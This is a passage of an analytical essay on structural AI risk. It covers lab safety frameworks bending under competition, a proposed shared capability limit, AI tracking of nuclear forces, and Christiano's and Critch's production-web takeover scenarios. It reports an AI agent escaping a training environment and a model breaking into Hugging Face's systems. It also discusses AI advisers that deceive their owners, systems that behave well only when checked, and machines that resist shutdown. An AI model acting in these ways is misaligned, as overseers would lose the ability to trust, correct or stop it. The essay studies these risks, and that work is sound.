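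Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, gave the example of the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident. President Carter's commission of inquiry had "accident" in its name, and it assigned a great deal of blame in its report. The NTSB's practice also supports Shah and Byrnes's reading of the word. Federal regulations define its investigations as fact-finding and leave fault and liability to others, so when the Board calls an event an "accident", it isn't saying that nobody was at fault. Krueger's concern about where people look for a remedy still stands, and the Board's recommendations support it.

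Krueger's post also includes a slide, adapted from one by Henry Ashton, on the legal scale of fault, which runs from intent through oblique intent, recklessness and negligence to accident. The Uber crash doesn't fit a single level, though very little about it was an accident in the strict sense. The Board found that the company had not adequately recognised the risk of automation complacency, which sounds like negligence. The company also deliberately deactivated Volvo's emergency braking without fully replacing it, which would be closer to recklessness if the people who made that choice understood that they were removing a backup.

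The scale measures only what a person knew. A reckless engineer can deserve blame even if a replacement would have made the same choice.

### What AI developers may do if a rival cuts corners

Frontier AI companies publish safety frameworks that describe the safeguards a model needs before they develop it further or release it. Some frameworks include provisions about competitors, which are unusually direct evidence that competition affects safety decisions.

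In April 2025, OpenAI wrote into its Preparedness Framework that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm rigorously that the risk landscape had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported immediate criticism of the clause.

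If companies kept to all four conditions, such a clause could not start a race to the bottom, because two companies that each had to stay more protective than the other could not keep undercutting each other. A company could still lower its safeguards most of the way to a careless rival's level. The condition about overall risk is the weakest. Once one dangerous system is available, every other developer can argue that releasing another adds little risk. Each might be right about its own release while the total risk kept growing.

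In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and OpenAI had determined that another upcoming system might have reached a critical level of cybersecurity capability.

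According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor, one executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put it more harshly in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that the company no longer promises to hold back potentially unsafe models if somebody else has released one first. Anthropic (2026) presented the revision as a way to strengthen what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Anthropic's later *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, has an appendix on commitments related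 to competitors.

Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its own adoption of its safety protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic have suggested that no single company can slow down without regulatory input.

Companies have a motive to blame competition for choices they would like to make anyway, so statements like these are weak evidence by themselves. Requests for outside constraint are somewhat better evidence. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They said that every company and country faces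 pressure not to slow down alone and that the tools to coordinate do not yet exist, according to The Decoder's summary of their statement.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this situation as a prisoner's dilemma, which is the standard model for it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by pressing ahead, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that both hold back. If developers are in that position, appeals to conscience will achieve little, and an enforceable agreement could make everyone better off by their own standards.

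### A shared limit

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed an agreement under which AI companies would accept common limits on how far AI may exceed human ability and would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Altman and Brockman argued that without shared rules, cautious companies would fall behind. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they said OpenAI's own pause in September, after an AI agent escaped from a training environment, came "at a real competitive cost". They did not propose a level for the first limit or say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

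OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* credits competition with driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power, and does not seek to abolish it. A rule that removed too much competition could therefore ease the pressure on safety decisions but make a concentration of power more likely.

They favoured measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Pachocki had suggested this the week before and published OpenAI's figures. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him acknowledging that the figures showed competitors where the company stood.

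Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea, published Anthropic's equivalent figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he doubted that the score could serve as the basis for a limit, because it reflects only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and misses reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for solving problems. In one of his examples, described in Lorica (2026), *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, the older OpenAI models GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss (a measure equivalent to perplexity) but capability scores of 127 and 149. In his other example, reported by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网 in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit on loss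 would have stopped the weaker model first.

Kaplan also thought that companies could easily evade the limit by changing their training to worsen the loss without making the model worse. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) share this concern in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They note that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter "Z", though it would predict ordinary text badly. They still judge the limit worth having, but weaker than other proposals for slowing AI development.

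Kaplan's remaining objection is the most relevant to how structure causes harm. If a rule restricts only pretraining, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. By changing incentives, a badly chosen limit could make misalignment more common even if everyone complied with it. Alongside loss, Kaplan wants to track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

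### The case for calling competition a cause

Competition among frontier developers does better on the one-agent test than the Uber crash did. Suppose that five developers each have a 10% chance of releasing a system that escapes control and causes a catastrophe, and that these chances are independent. The numbers are invented, but they show how the argument works:

| Change | Calculation | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
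|---|---|---|
| None | 1 − 0.9⁵ | 41% |
| One developer becomes perfectly safe | 1 − 0.9⁴ | 34% |
| Less pressure lowers every developer's chance to 2% | 1 − 0.98⁵ | 10% |

Completely reforming one of the five companies removes about a sixth of the risk, while relieving the competitive pressure on all five removes about three quarters. If a cause is something whose removal would have made the outcome much less likely, competition fits that definition better than any single developer does.

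This argument depends on how little freedom developers have. OpenAI's September pause shows that a company can stop for a while without an agreement, at least after a frightening incident. Amodei argues that competition can also spread good practice. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he writes that other companies become much more interested in a responsible practice when recruits tell them it is why they chose Anthropic. He calls this a "Race to the Top". If he is right, one developer can also lower the risk from the others, and the table understates what a single company can do. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic must also race toward superintelligence to have this influence, which encourages everyone else to race, and that its standards are still far too low.

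The pressure seems strong enough to matter. In September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted Pachocki's view that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He and other leaders continue to ask for common rules, which suggests they do not expect voluntary restraint to be enough.

On both tests, competition over safety is a risk factor rather than a source of catastrophe. Each 10% in the table is the chance that a developer's system fails, so the remaining-risk test gives zero. It also gives zero for misuse. A company that rushes out a model with weak safeguards may give an attacker a weapon, but a catastrophe still requires someone to attack. On the last-step test, the final event is the system's escape or the attack, just as the final event in Tempe was the car's collision. Competition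 that displaces people from important decisions altogether is a different case.

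## AI tracking of nuclear forces and the risk of war

In the Uber crash and in races between AI developers, competition causes harm only through an AI system that fails or someone abuses. AI could also make nuclear war more likely even if every AI system works exactly as its owners want.

Peace between nuclear powers depends partly on second-strike capability, which is a state's ability to retaliate with devastating force after a nuclear attack. As long as both sides have it, attacking first is suicidal. States protect this capability largely by hiding weapons. The United States relies most on submarines, while Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said an attacker could take this capability away by destroying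 all of a rival's weapons at once, disabling the networks that carry launch orders, or intercepting the missiles that survive.

Destroying nuclear weapons requires finding them, which is largely a problem of analysing data. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures for training recognition software. Even an approximate position would help an attacker, because in most unclassified models the attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher might be, and a smaller area requires fewer warheads. To find submarines, software could combine faint traces from many sensors, such as sound, the disturbance of the local magnetic field by a steel hull, and perhaps a slight wake on the surface.

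Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that a state that fears losing its hidden weapons has a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if its aims are purely defensive.

### When a defensive state would strike first

The numbers in this example are invented. A state in a crisis can strike now or wait. If it waits and no attack comes, it loses nothing. Being struck first would cost it 60. Striking first would cost 54, because the rival's hidden weapons would survive and hit back. If p is the probability that the rival will attack, waiting costs 60p on average, so striking is better only if

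60p > 54, or p > 54/60 = 90%

If both sides learn to track each other's weapons, being struck first would mean a loss of 100, because the victim would lose nearly all its weapons and must accept the attacker's terms. Striking first would mean a loss of only 20, because the victim would have little left to retaliate with. The threshold would fall to 20/100, or 20%.

| Who can track the other's weapons | Cost of being struck first | Cost of striking first | Strike if an attack is likelier than |
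|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| Both sides | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Only this state | 60 | 20 | 33% |
| Only its rival | 100 | 54 | 54% |

The state is no more aggressive than before and still prefers peace to any kind of war, but it would now strike first at a 30% chance of attack, when it would previously have waited. The rival can do the same calculation, so each side has more reason to expect an attack. As a result, the estimated probability of attack, p, rises while the threshold for striking first falls.

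In the last row, the state has no tracking software, but its threshold still drops from 90% to 54% because its rival might be able to find its weapons. It could start a war with old missiles, on human orders, without using any AI. The rival might even have built its surveillance for good reasons. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, note that better observation from space also makes arms control agreements easier to verify and surprise less likely.

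Real leaders have more than two options, and they are more reluctant to attack than this calculation implies. Winter-Levy points out that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union when it alone had nuclear weapons, partly because its leaders didn't think the public would tolerate it. The direction of the change is therefore more believable than the percentages.

The European railways of 1914, whose importance historians dispute, may have changed governments' incentives in a similar way, since a government that mobilised second risked being caught unready. AI tracking might also be harder for other states to assess than a railway. Winter-Levy says that if a state suddenly became much better at analysing data it already collected, other states might not know. A government could then be unaware that its weapons were exposed, or fear that they were when they were not.

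### Submarines

Most of the recent specialist research suggests that AI is unlikely to expose submarines soon. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that the only combination that improves detection is AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound. Sanchez calls the improvement evolutionary and considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

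*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) explains why better software has limits. Searching a large, noisy area of ocean involves thousands or millions of decisions an hour about whether a faint signal is a submarine. If the software is too sensitive, false alarms overwhelm its users, but if it is less sensitive, it misses real submarines. Nuclear submarines are already so quiet that they occasionally collide. They also move, so a submarine may enter water that has already been searched. New sensors are easier to install and maintain close to home, where Russia and China keep their missile submarines, so Stefanick expects the technology to protect submarines more than it threatens them. He thinks missile submarines will probably remain reliable second-strike forces for at least 20 years.

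China is trying to build a network that would find American submarines. Its "Transparent Ocean" strategy combines seabed sensors, relay buoys, ships, aircraft and satellites, and uses AI to merge their data. In *China's Undersea Strategy*, Horowitz (2026) told a US congressional commission that the system was still in development. He called it a clear threat to American undersea superiority over time, but thought AI was unlikely to make the ocean transparent because communicating underwater is so difficult.

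*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues the opposite, mainly on grounds of cost. By the mid-2030s, AI could do much of the engineering that makes military hardware expensive and cut its price by a factor of ten. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, which favours the attacker. If interceptors fell to $100,000 while the rival's missiles stayed at $1 million, the defence would have the advantage. A state with a large lead in AI could afford tens of thousands of interceptors, fleets of radar and laser satellites to spot submarines, and underwater drones to follow them.

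Lower prices don't remove the physical obstacles. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that a submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres makes no detectable surface waves, so more radar satellites would not help. Pimpale's laser satellites could detect submarines down to about 200 metres, but only in clear weather. The sceptics seem right about the technology that exists. Their forecasts are less reassuring if AI greatly speeds up military research, because they depend on the side hiding its forces having time to respond. Winter-Levy considers it critical how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage compared with how fast threatened states adapt.

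### Mobile launchers

Launchers on land are easier to find than submarines. Optical satellites can watch a given place only in daylight and when there is little cloud, which is about 30% of the time on average, but radar satellites work at night and in all weather. *Hide and Seek*, an MIT thesis, estimated that tracking mobile launchers from space would take 50 or more radar satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars.

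That cost is probably falling. Fetter and Sankaran report that the Finnish company ICEYE builds small radar satellites for $5–10 million each, so a thousand would cost $5–10 billion. Each covers only about a hundredth of the area that the large satellites in an earlier US government study would have covered, but hundreds or thousands together could persistently monitor the Earth's surface.

The 2026 war with Iran offers some evidence from combat, though it involved conventional missiles. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that the US military used an AI system called Maven to identify priority targets. Israel claimed to have destroyed more than 300 launchers. The missile researcher Fabian Hoffmann, quoted by the news site Hvylya, had already described Israel's 2025 air campaign as arguably the first to hit mobile launchers successfully on a large scale. CSIS's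 *Is the Hunt Back On?* cites recent attacks on strategic forces to argue that China's nuclear force is significantly less survivable than policymakers might expect.

These campaigns still fell well short of what a nuclear first strike requires. In mid-March 2026 Israeli officials said about two-thirds of Iran's launchers had been destroyed, and The Express Tribune's *Iran's missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026) reported that a week of intensive bombing had barely changed the number left. The Irish Times' *The hunt for Iran's ballistic missile crews* (2026) cites analysts who thought 100 to 200 might remain. It also reports that satellites quickly detect the heat when a crew fires a missile. That helps an air force hunt launchers over several weeks, but an attacker trying to prevent nuclear retaliation has to find the launchers before they fire.

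An attacker also has to find nearly all of the launchers. With an independent 99% chance of locating each of 100 launchers, it would have only a 37% chance of locating them all (0.99¹⁰⁰). People disagree about whether destroying most of them would be enough. Winter-Levy says most academics think even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons would do unacceptable damage, so destroying the rest would achieve little. US policy has long followed a different view, called damage limitation, that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Leaders who take this view might be tempted to strike first even with imperfect tracking. In the invented example, their loss from striking first would fall from 54 to somewhere above 20, and the threshold would fall too.

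### Decoys and the cost of hiding

A state can often hide its missile launchers cheaply by covering roads with netting, building dummy launchers or driving the real ones faster. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a launcher that looked like an ordinary semi-truck, which would have been indistinguishable in satellite images from the hundreds of thousands of others on Soviet roads. Fetter and Sankaran suggest that generative AI could add fake radio traffic, with hundreds of decoy transmitters for every real one. A state may also save its best methods of deception for wartime, so an attacker cannot be confident that software trained on peacetime data would detect them.

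Doubt of this kind raises the threshold back up. Suppose both sides have tracking systems, but the state in the example thinks there is an even chance that they work. Its average loss from striking first is then 37, halfway between 20 and 54, and its average loss from being struck is 80. The threshold is 37/80, or about 46%, which is much safer than 20% but still far below the original 90%.

Some ways of protecting weapons create other dangers. Winter-Levy notes that launchers that drive faster have more accidents, and that a government that fears losing its communications may let lower-ranking officers decide to launch. Pimpale expects that if states merely believe AI will weaken their deterrent, they will build more weapons, shorten the time for decisions and rely more on launching at the first warning of an attack.

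*China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies, which found that military researchers already worried that American AI could help find and strike the country's missiles. Even if the sceptical research on submarines is correct, it may do little to reassure them, because China also depends on land-based launchers and cannot inspect American software.

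### Why nuclear war remains the separate hazard

If AI tracking makes nuclear war more likely in this way, structural conditions can raise the risk of catastrophe without AI misuse or misalignment. A frightened state with no tracking system of its own might attack first against a rival that has one. In that war, nobody would have used AI to cause harm, and no AI system would have defied its developer or user. If the state with the tracking system instead used it to aim a disarming strike, that would count as misuse, because the state would be deliberately using AI to cause harm.

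The one-agent test gives a mixed result. A more patient leader might prevent a war in one particular crisis. But replacing that leader would not change the incentives that the next leader faced, so the higher risk over many crises is structural.

Structure is still not a source of catastrophe here, because nuclear war is a separate hazard that can arise without AI. Clarke's *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) therefore lists the loss of nuclear stability under ways that AI worsens other sources of existential risk. A commenter proposed moving such dangerous technologies to the category for risk factors. Clarke replied that the entry was for technologies that are themselves a source of existential risk, as in a full-scale nuclear war that leads to unrecoverable collapse, but admitted that the boundary was fuzzy. Clarke puts a smaller war, which would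 only damage trust and make other dangers harder to manage, under risk factors. The war's category therefore depends on its size, but AI tracking is a risk factor for the war in both cases.

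## Companies run by competing AI systems

AI tracking raises the risk of a catastrophic war, which states could also fight without AI. Two well-known scenarios from AI safety research don't depend on a war. In both, companies and public bodies hand decisions to AI systems, each for its own reasons, until people can no longer take back control of them. AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described one scenario in 2019, and AI researcher Andrew Critch described the other in 2021. Both are thought experiments, which can make a route to catastrophe easier to examine but are not evidence of how likely it is.

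### Goals that are easy to measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano starts from the difference between persuading someone and helping them. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It is much harder to use trial and error to help Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to increase someone's wealth on paper than their real control over resources.

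Institutions already favour goals they can measure. Machine learning strengthens this tendency because it can search a huge number of strategies for one that improves the figures. In part one of the essay, the figures gradually stop reflecting what people wanted. Companies pursue profit, which eventually comes mostly from manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Police forces reduce complaints by hiding their failures and coercing citizens. Investors own increasingly profitable companies and try to use the money to affect the world, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded.

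For a while, people notice these problems, choose better measures and ban the worst abuses. Then the system becomes too complex for people to reason about, so fixing it also requires automated trial and error, which has its own easily measured goal. States that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Informed people disagree about whether anything is wrong, because many people really are getting richer and the trend resembles ordinary corporate lobbying. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, but eventually they lose any real ability to influence where society is going. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". Part two of the essay covers a more familiar kind of misalignment, in which AI systems seek influence for themselves.

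### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells several versions of a story about automated companies. "Multipolar" means having many powerful actors instead of one. In the first version, technology companies sell AI "management assistants" that analyse a company's finances and communications and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon let the software manage their staff directly. The most automated companies trade with one another and form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. These companies eventually use up resources that humans, but not machines, need to survive, although no company set out to do so.

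At almost every step, somebody could in principle have stopped the process.

| Step | Who could stop it | Why it continues |
|---|---|---|
| Companies let software do the work of managers, sometimes including the chief executive | Managers and owners | Companies that refuse fall behind their competitors |
| Automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities trade with one another and with robotic manufacturers | Outside suppliers | The web can operate without them |
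| One company develops an AI engineer that can also improve the management software, and most companies in the web replace all their human workers | Workers | Machines are faster and cheaper, and the workers receive very generous retirement packages |
| The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies | Banks and regulators | Audits reveal little without a trail of ordinary payments |
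| Goods become plentiful and very cheap, while the companies' purpose becomes unclear | Boards and courts | Boards cannot tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them, and courts see no harm to consumers |
| People realise that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival | Governments and the public | The facilities are well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs |
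| The companies use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen | Nobody | People have already lost the ability to shut the companies down |

In another version of Critch's scenario, governments fail to stop the process, though they seem to have the best chance because they could act while they still had more power than the companies. Banks automate instead of losing their customers, and governments demand detailed reports on what the companies are doing. Some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then relax their own rules or lose influence. By the time people ask for a shutdown, it would require a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

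A reviewer of the post objected that Critch assumes a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change, when in reality big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can turn against a product. Each failure to stop the process is believable alone, but his scenario requires all of them, and the objection suggests that at least some would take much longer than Critch imagines. Researchers have done little to quantify such delays. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability*, which models what the group calls the "oversight race", describes itself as a proof of concept and mentions no earlier quantitative treatment.

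### Robust agent-agnostic processes

Critch uses the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process that tends to reach the same result whichever people, companies or machines carry out its steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one person, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times without changing the destination. Persuading the whole group to eat somewhere else may even be easier than keeping one member away from the restaurant.

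Such a process usually has a control loop, a mechanism that brings it back on course after a disturbance. In the production web, that mechanism is competition. If a cautious company refuses to automate, it loses business to a competitor that does, and the competitor takes over its role. Critch illustrates this with several versions of the story. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers, and in another, independent trading programs transform the economy within a couple of years. All the versions end in human extinction, but Critch wrote the endings, so they illustrate the concept without being evidence that a real economy would behave this way.

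These processes can also be beneficial. Critch supports a proposal for a market in which regulators compete to find solutions to AI risks, because it could protect society whichever organisations took part.

Clarke and Whittlestone consider the concept essentially the same as the structural perspective. Harm from such a process passes the one-agent test because replacing any one company or AI system would not change the result. But every route to the harm may still involve misalignment, as with the five companies about to release unsafe systems.

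Critch thinks the catastrophe has two compatible explanations, much as biology and chemistry can both describe the human body. One is that many agents each played a significant part. The other is that competitive pressure gradually deprived humans of control and then drove them extinct. The first suggests giving every AI system a strong preference against human extinction, and the second suggests reducing the pressure and making cooperation easier. Critch considers both approaches valuable and arguably necessary. He and Stuart Russell later classified AI risks by who is accountable for them.

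### Would loyal systems let this happen?

In the comments under Critch's post, Christiano argued that the production web depends on AI systems that fail to serve their owners. He said that an AI chief executive trying to do what the shareholders want would still automate the company, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as possible, but would then use the proceeds as the shareholders wish. He asked Critch at what point such a company would start using its resources against its shareholders.

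Christiano raised the same objection to the ending. The machines in the story secure electricity and build factories, so if drinking water became scarce, loyal machines would presumably work just as hard to secure water for people. They would also warn their boards about the approaching disaster. He concluded that the systems in the story could do much better for their owners, know this, and don't care. In his view, the scenario is dangerous precisely to the extent that the systems are misaligned.

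Part of Critch's text supports this reading. He writes that the companies only loosely aim to maximise production, and that their "true objectives" are large, opaque networks of parameters that developers trained to produce good business results. Christiano said this sounded like a direct statement that the companies were misaligned. Critch accepted "misaligned", though he would have preferred "imperfectly aligned".

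Critch's main reply was that alignment is a matter of degree. In his scenario, an AI chief executive at first meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead, so it is following instructions throughout. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement. Critch mentions antitrust law as one obstacle.

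Critch also warned against treating nearly perfect alignment as perfect:

0.9999^1,000,000 ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴

A number slightly below 1 becomes practically zero when multiplied by itself a million times. Applying this to a company assumes that small failures compound and that nobody corrects them. A system that reports its mistakes to its owners and helps fix them would not decline in this way.

Christiano considered the AI chief executive, which keeps the board happy with each decision while moving further from what the board really wants, a standard example of misalignment. He viewed a system that behaves well only when people can check in the same way.

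Another commenter suggested that the disagreement might depend on how difficult the checks are. If a small team could correct the system in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned, and competition caused much of the trouble by making even that delay too long to accept. If the checks required a large share of the work that went into training the system, Christiano's description would fit better. This seems right, and it makes part of the dispute an empirical question about how the amount of work oversight takes changes as AI improves.

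A week after Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), in which society handles AI more competently than he expects, but alignment is somewhat harder and the outcome is worse than he expects. He said in the discussion that the story was not about machines that tried to help humans but failed because of how the machines interacted with each other.

### Competition between people with loyal AI

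Critch also described a version in which the machines are loyal to the people who use them. Two societies, A and B, both want to preserve human values. A group emerges within A that cares more about efficient business than about those values, but the change is too subtle to alarm the leaders of either society. The group makes A more productive, A begins to threaten B, and B lets a similar group grow to keep up. These groups gain power, and eventually they too lose control of their future, perhaps willingly or through carelessness.

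This avoids the objection about disloyal machines, but it requires the group that cares less about people to outcompete everyone else. Christiano doubted it would. People who care about human welfare can also invest most of their money, and he thought protecting human life and comfort would cost only a small fraction of a rapidly growing economy.

He gave a numerical example. Suppose that the average saver reinvests 99% of their income, while somebody who spends more on human welfare reinvests only 95%. Christiano estimated that by the time the economy had grown by a factor of 10,000, the second person's share of it would have fallen by about half. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income saved, the loss is even smaller. The second person's wealth grows by a factor of

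10,000^(0.95/0.99) ≈ 6,900

so their share falls by only about 31%, and they still become thousands of times richer. Christiano added that taxes typically move much more than this from high savers to low savers. He thought competition was more likely to do serious harm through war or insecure property rights, in which case people should be discussing treaties.

Critch agreed that supporting humans would take very few resources in the long run, but he thought ignoring human values could still be a decisive advantage early on, while the economy was changing quickly. The easiest way for society B to gain influence might be to copy or invest in the efficient group in society A. Such groups would have similar, simple aims, so they might cooperate with one another more easily than the two societies could.

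Christiano asked for a concrete example. If American and Chinese manufacturers freely shared their best methods, both industries might grow faster, but an American company that gave its methods away would lose out to one that sold them. Competition should therefore eliminate the cooperative companies that Critch's argument depends on. Critch replied that two monopolies might charge each other lower prices if both benefited. That is possible, but it does not explain why the monopolies would be better at making such deals than people with loyal AI negotiators. Christiano and Critch did not resolve the disagreement, and Critch planned to write more about it.

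Carl Shulman, another researcher, thought that governments would intervene. A few powers control a large share of the world's economy, and they have regulated companies and invaded countries for much less serious reasons than human extinction. If their AI advisers were honest and highly capable, they would warn leaders that unregulated competition would kill them and everyone else. A handful of leaders trying to save their own lives could also reach an agreement more easily than thousands of companies. Shulman concluded that reasonably good alignment between each AI system and its user would eliminate most of the risk.

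Critch was less optimistic. He estimated at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control and safety this century until humans went extinct against their will, and about a 3% chance at most that a single power would take over the world. These are personal estimates, and the 10% is not conditional on all the AI systems being loyal, so it doesn't measure the risk that would remain if they were. Shulman accepted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably would not.

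Other commenters asked why loyal AI systems could not work out the necessary agreements themselves. Christiano agreed with Critch that alignment alone does not make a system good at bargaining. But highly capable systems would be useful to people who wanted an agreement, and Critch's scenario requires bargaining to keep failing even with the systems' help.

### The risk that remains without misalignment

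Competition and existing institutions are enough to produce the early steps in *What failure looks like*. Organisations adopt AI because it improves the figures people use to judge them, and cautious states fall behind. But the later steps involve AI advisers that trick their clients, and those advisers are misaligned because they are not trying to do what their clients want. If M is zero, meaning there is no misuse or misalignment, investors can ask whether their money achieved anything and get an honest answer, and ministers can find out whether crime has really fallen. Setting M to zero also rules out companies deliberately using loyal AI to manipulate customers, because that is misuse.

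Christiano says the essay describes the main problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment". Intent alignment means getting AI systems to try to do what their operators want. On that definition, structure is a risk factor in this scenario, because under the remaining-risk test, little or no risk would be left once the systems stopped deceiving the people who relied on them.

A weaker definition of alignment gives a different answer. Suppose a police force asks its AI system for fewer complaints, and the system delivers them by hiding information. The system is aligned if alignment only means producing the result the organisation asked for. Much of part one could then happen without misalignment or anyone intending harm. This may explain why Clarke and Whittlestone place the story outside both misuse and accident. *How plausible are AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) includes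 this story and the production web among scenarios of AI takeover. It defines takeover as a situation in which AI systems with goals that are undesirable by human standards make the most consequential decisions about the future.

Competition alone can drive further steps in the production web. Companies with loyal software could automate management, replace their workers, stop using banks and trade mostly with one another. Misalignment becomes necessary for the steps in which boards can no longer get honest explanations, companies stop using their resources for their owners, and factories resist their owners' attempts to shut them down.

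In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined 100 billion AI employees to explain why delegation could become irreversible. Together they would be much more powerful than humans, and almost all of them would oppose any attempt to undo the delegation. If they were loyal to their owners, they would stop when their owners asked, but they might still resist everyone else. People who wanted to stop the production web could then be in conflict with owners who wanted it to continue, with loyal machines on both sides.

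Competition alone could also destroy water and farmland, just as fishing fleets can exhaust a sea even though every captain would prefer a common limit. Even a company that serves its stated goal perfectly may harm its owners. One commenter pointed out that a company can raise its share value by poisoning its shareholders. But people who are running out of drinking water have an unusually strong reason to agree on a limit, and loyal AI systems could warn them early and help enforce it. The remaining risk may therefore be above zero, but a catastrophe would require informed people to keep failing to cooperate for their own survival while they still had the power to do so.

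Critch accepted much of this conclusion. He agreed with Rohin Shah's comment that the story would no longer seem very plausible if either the misalignment or the failure to coordinate disappeared or became much less severe. The causes overlap, as in the earlier example of a catastrophe that required both a race and a misaligned system. Solving alignment might prevent most production-web catastrophes, but an agreement to limit competition might too, so Christiano's argument does not make such an agreement less useful.

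In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano agreed that people would have a better chance of understanding AI systems if there were fewer of them and more human work went into deploying each one. But he said that some risk would remain even if almost every such factor he discussed were removed. Misalignment is therefore a possible source of catastrophe even under weak structural pressure. The original production web gives much less support for the reverse claim, that structural pressure could cause a catastrophe with little misalignment.

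Critch's story of two societies comes closer to showing that structure can be a source of catastrophe, because its argument holds even if every machine obeys its user. Its weak point is the claim that groups with less concern for people would win, which Christiano's savings example makes doubtful. Kulveit and colleagues later gave a different reason why competition might push people aside, based on what happens when institutions no longer need human participation.

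## Gradual disempowerment: the case for catastrophe without a bad actor

In Critch's story of two societies, people lose control because groups that care little about human welfare outcompete everyone else. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) reaches a similar ending without relying on such groups. It argues that companies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, think, fight and pay taxes. If AI can meet these needs more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to serve people, even if nobody wants to harm anyone.

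Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state. "Gradual Disempowerment" argues that this loss could become permanent and might end in extinction. Krueger, who objected to calling foreseeable AI disasters accidents, is one of the paper's six authors.

### The argument in six claims

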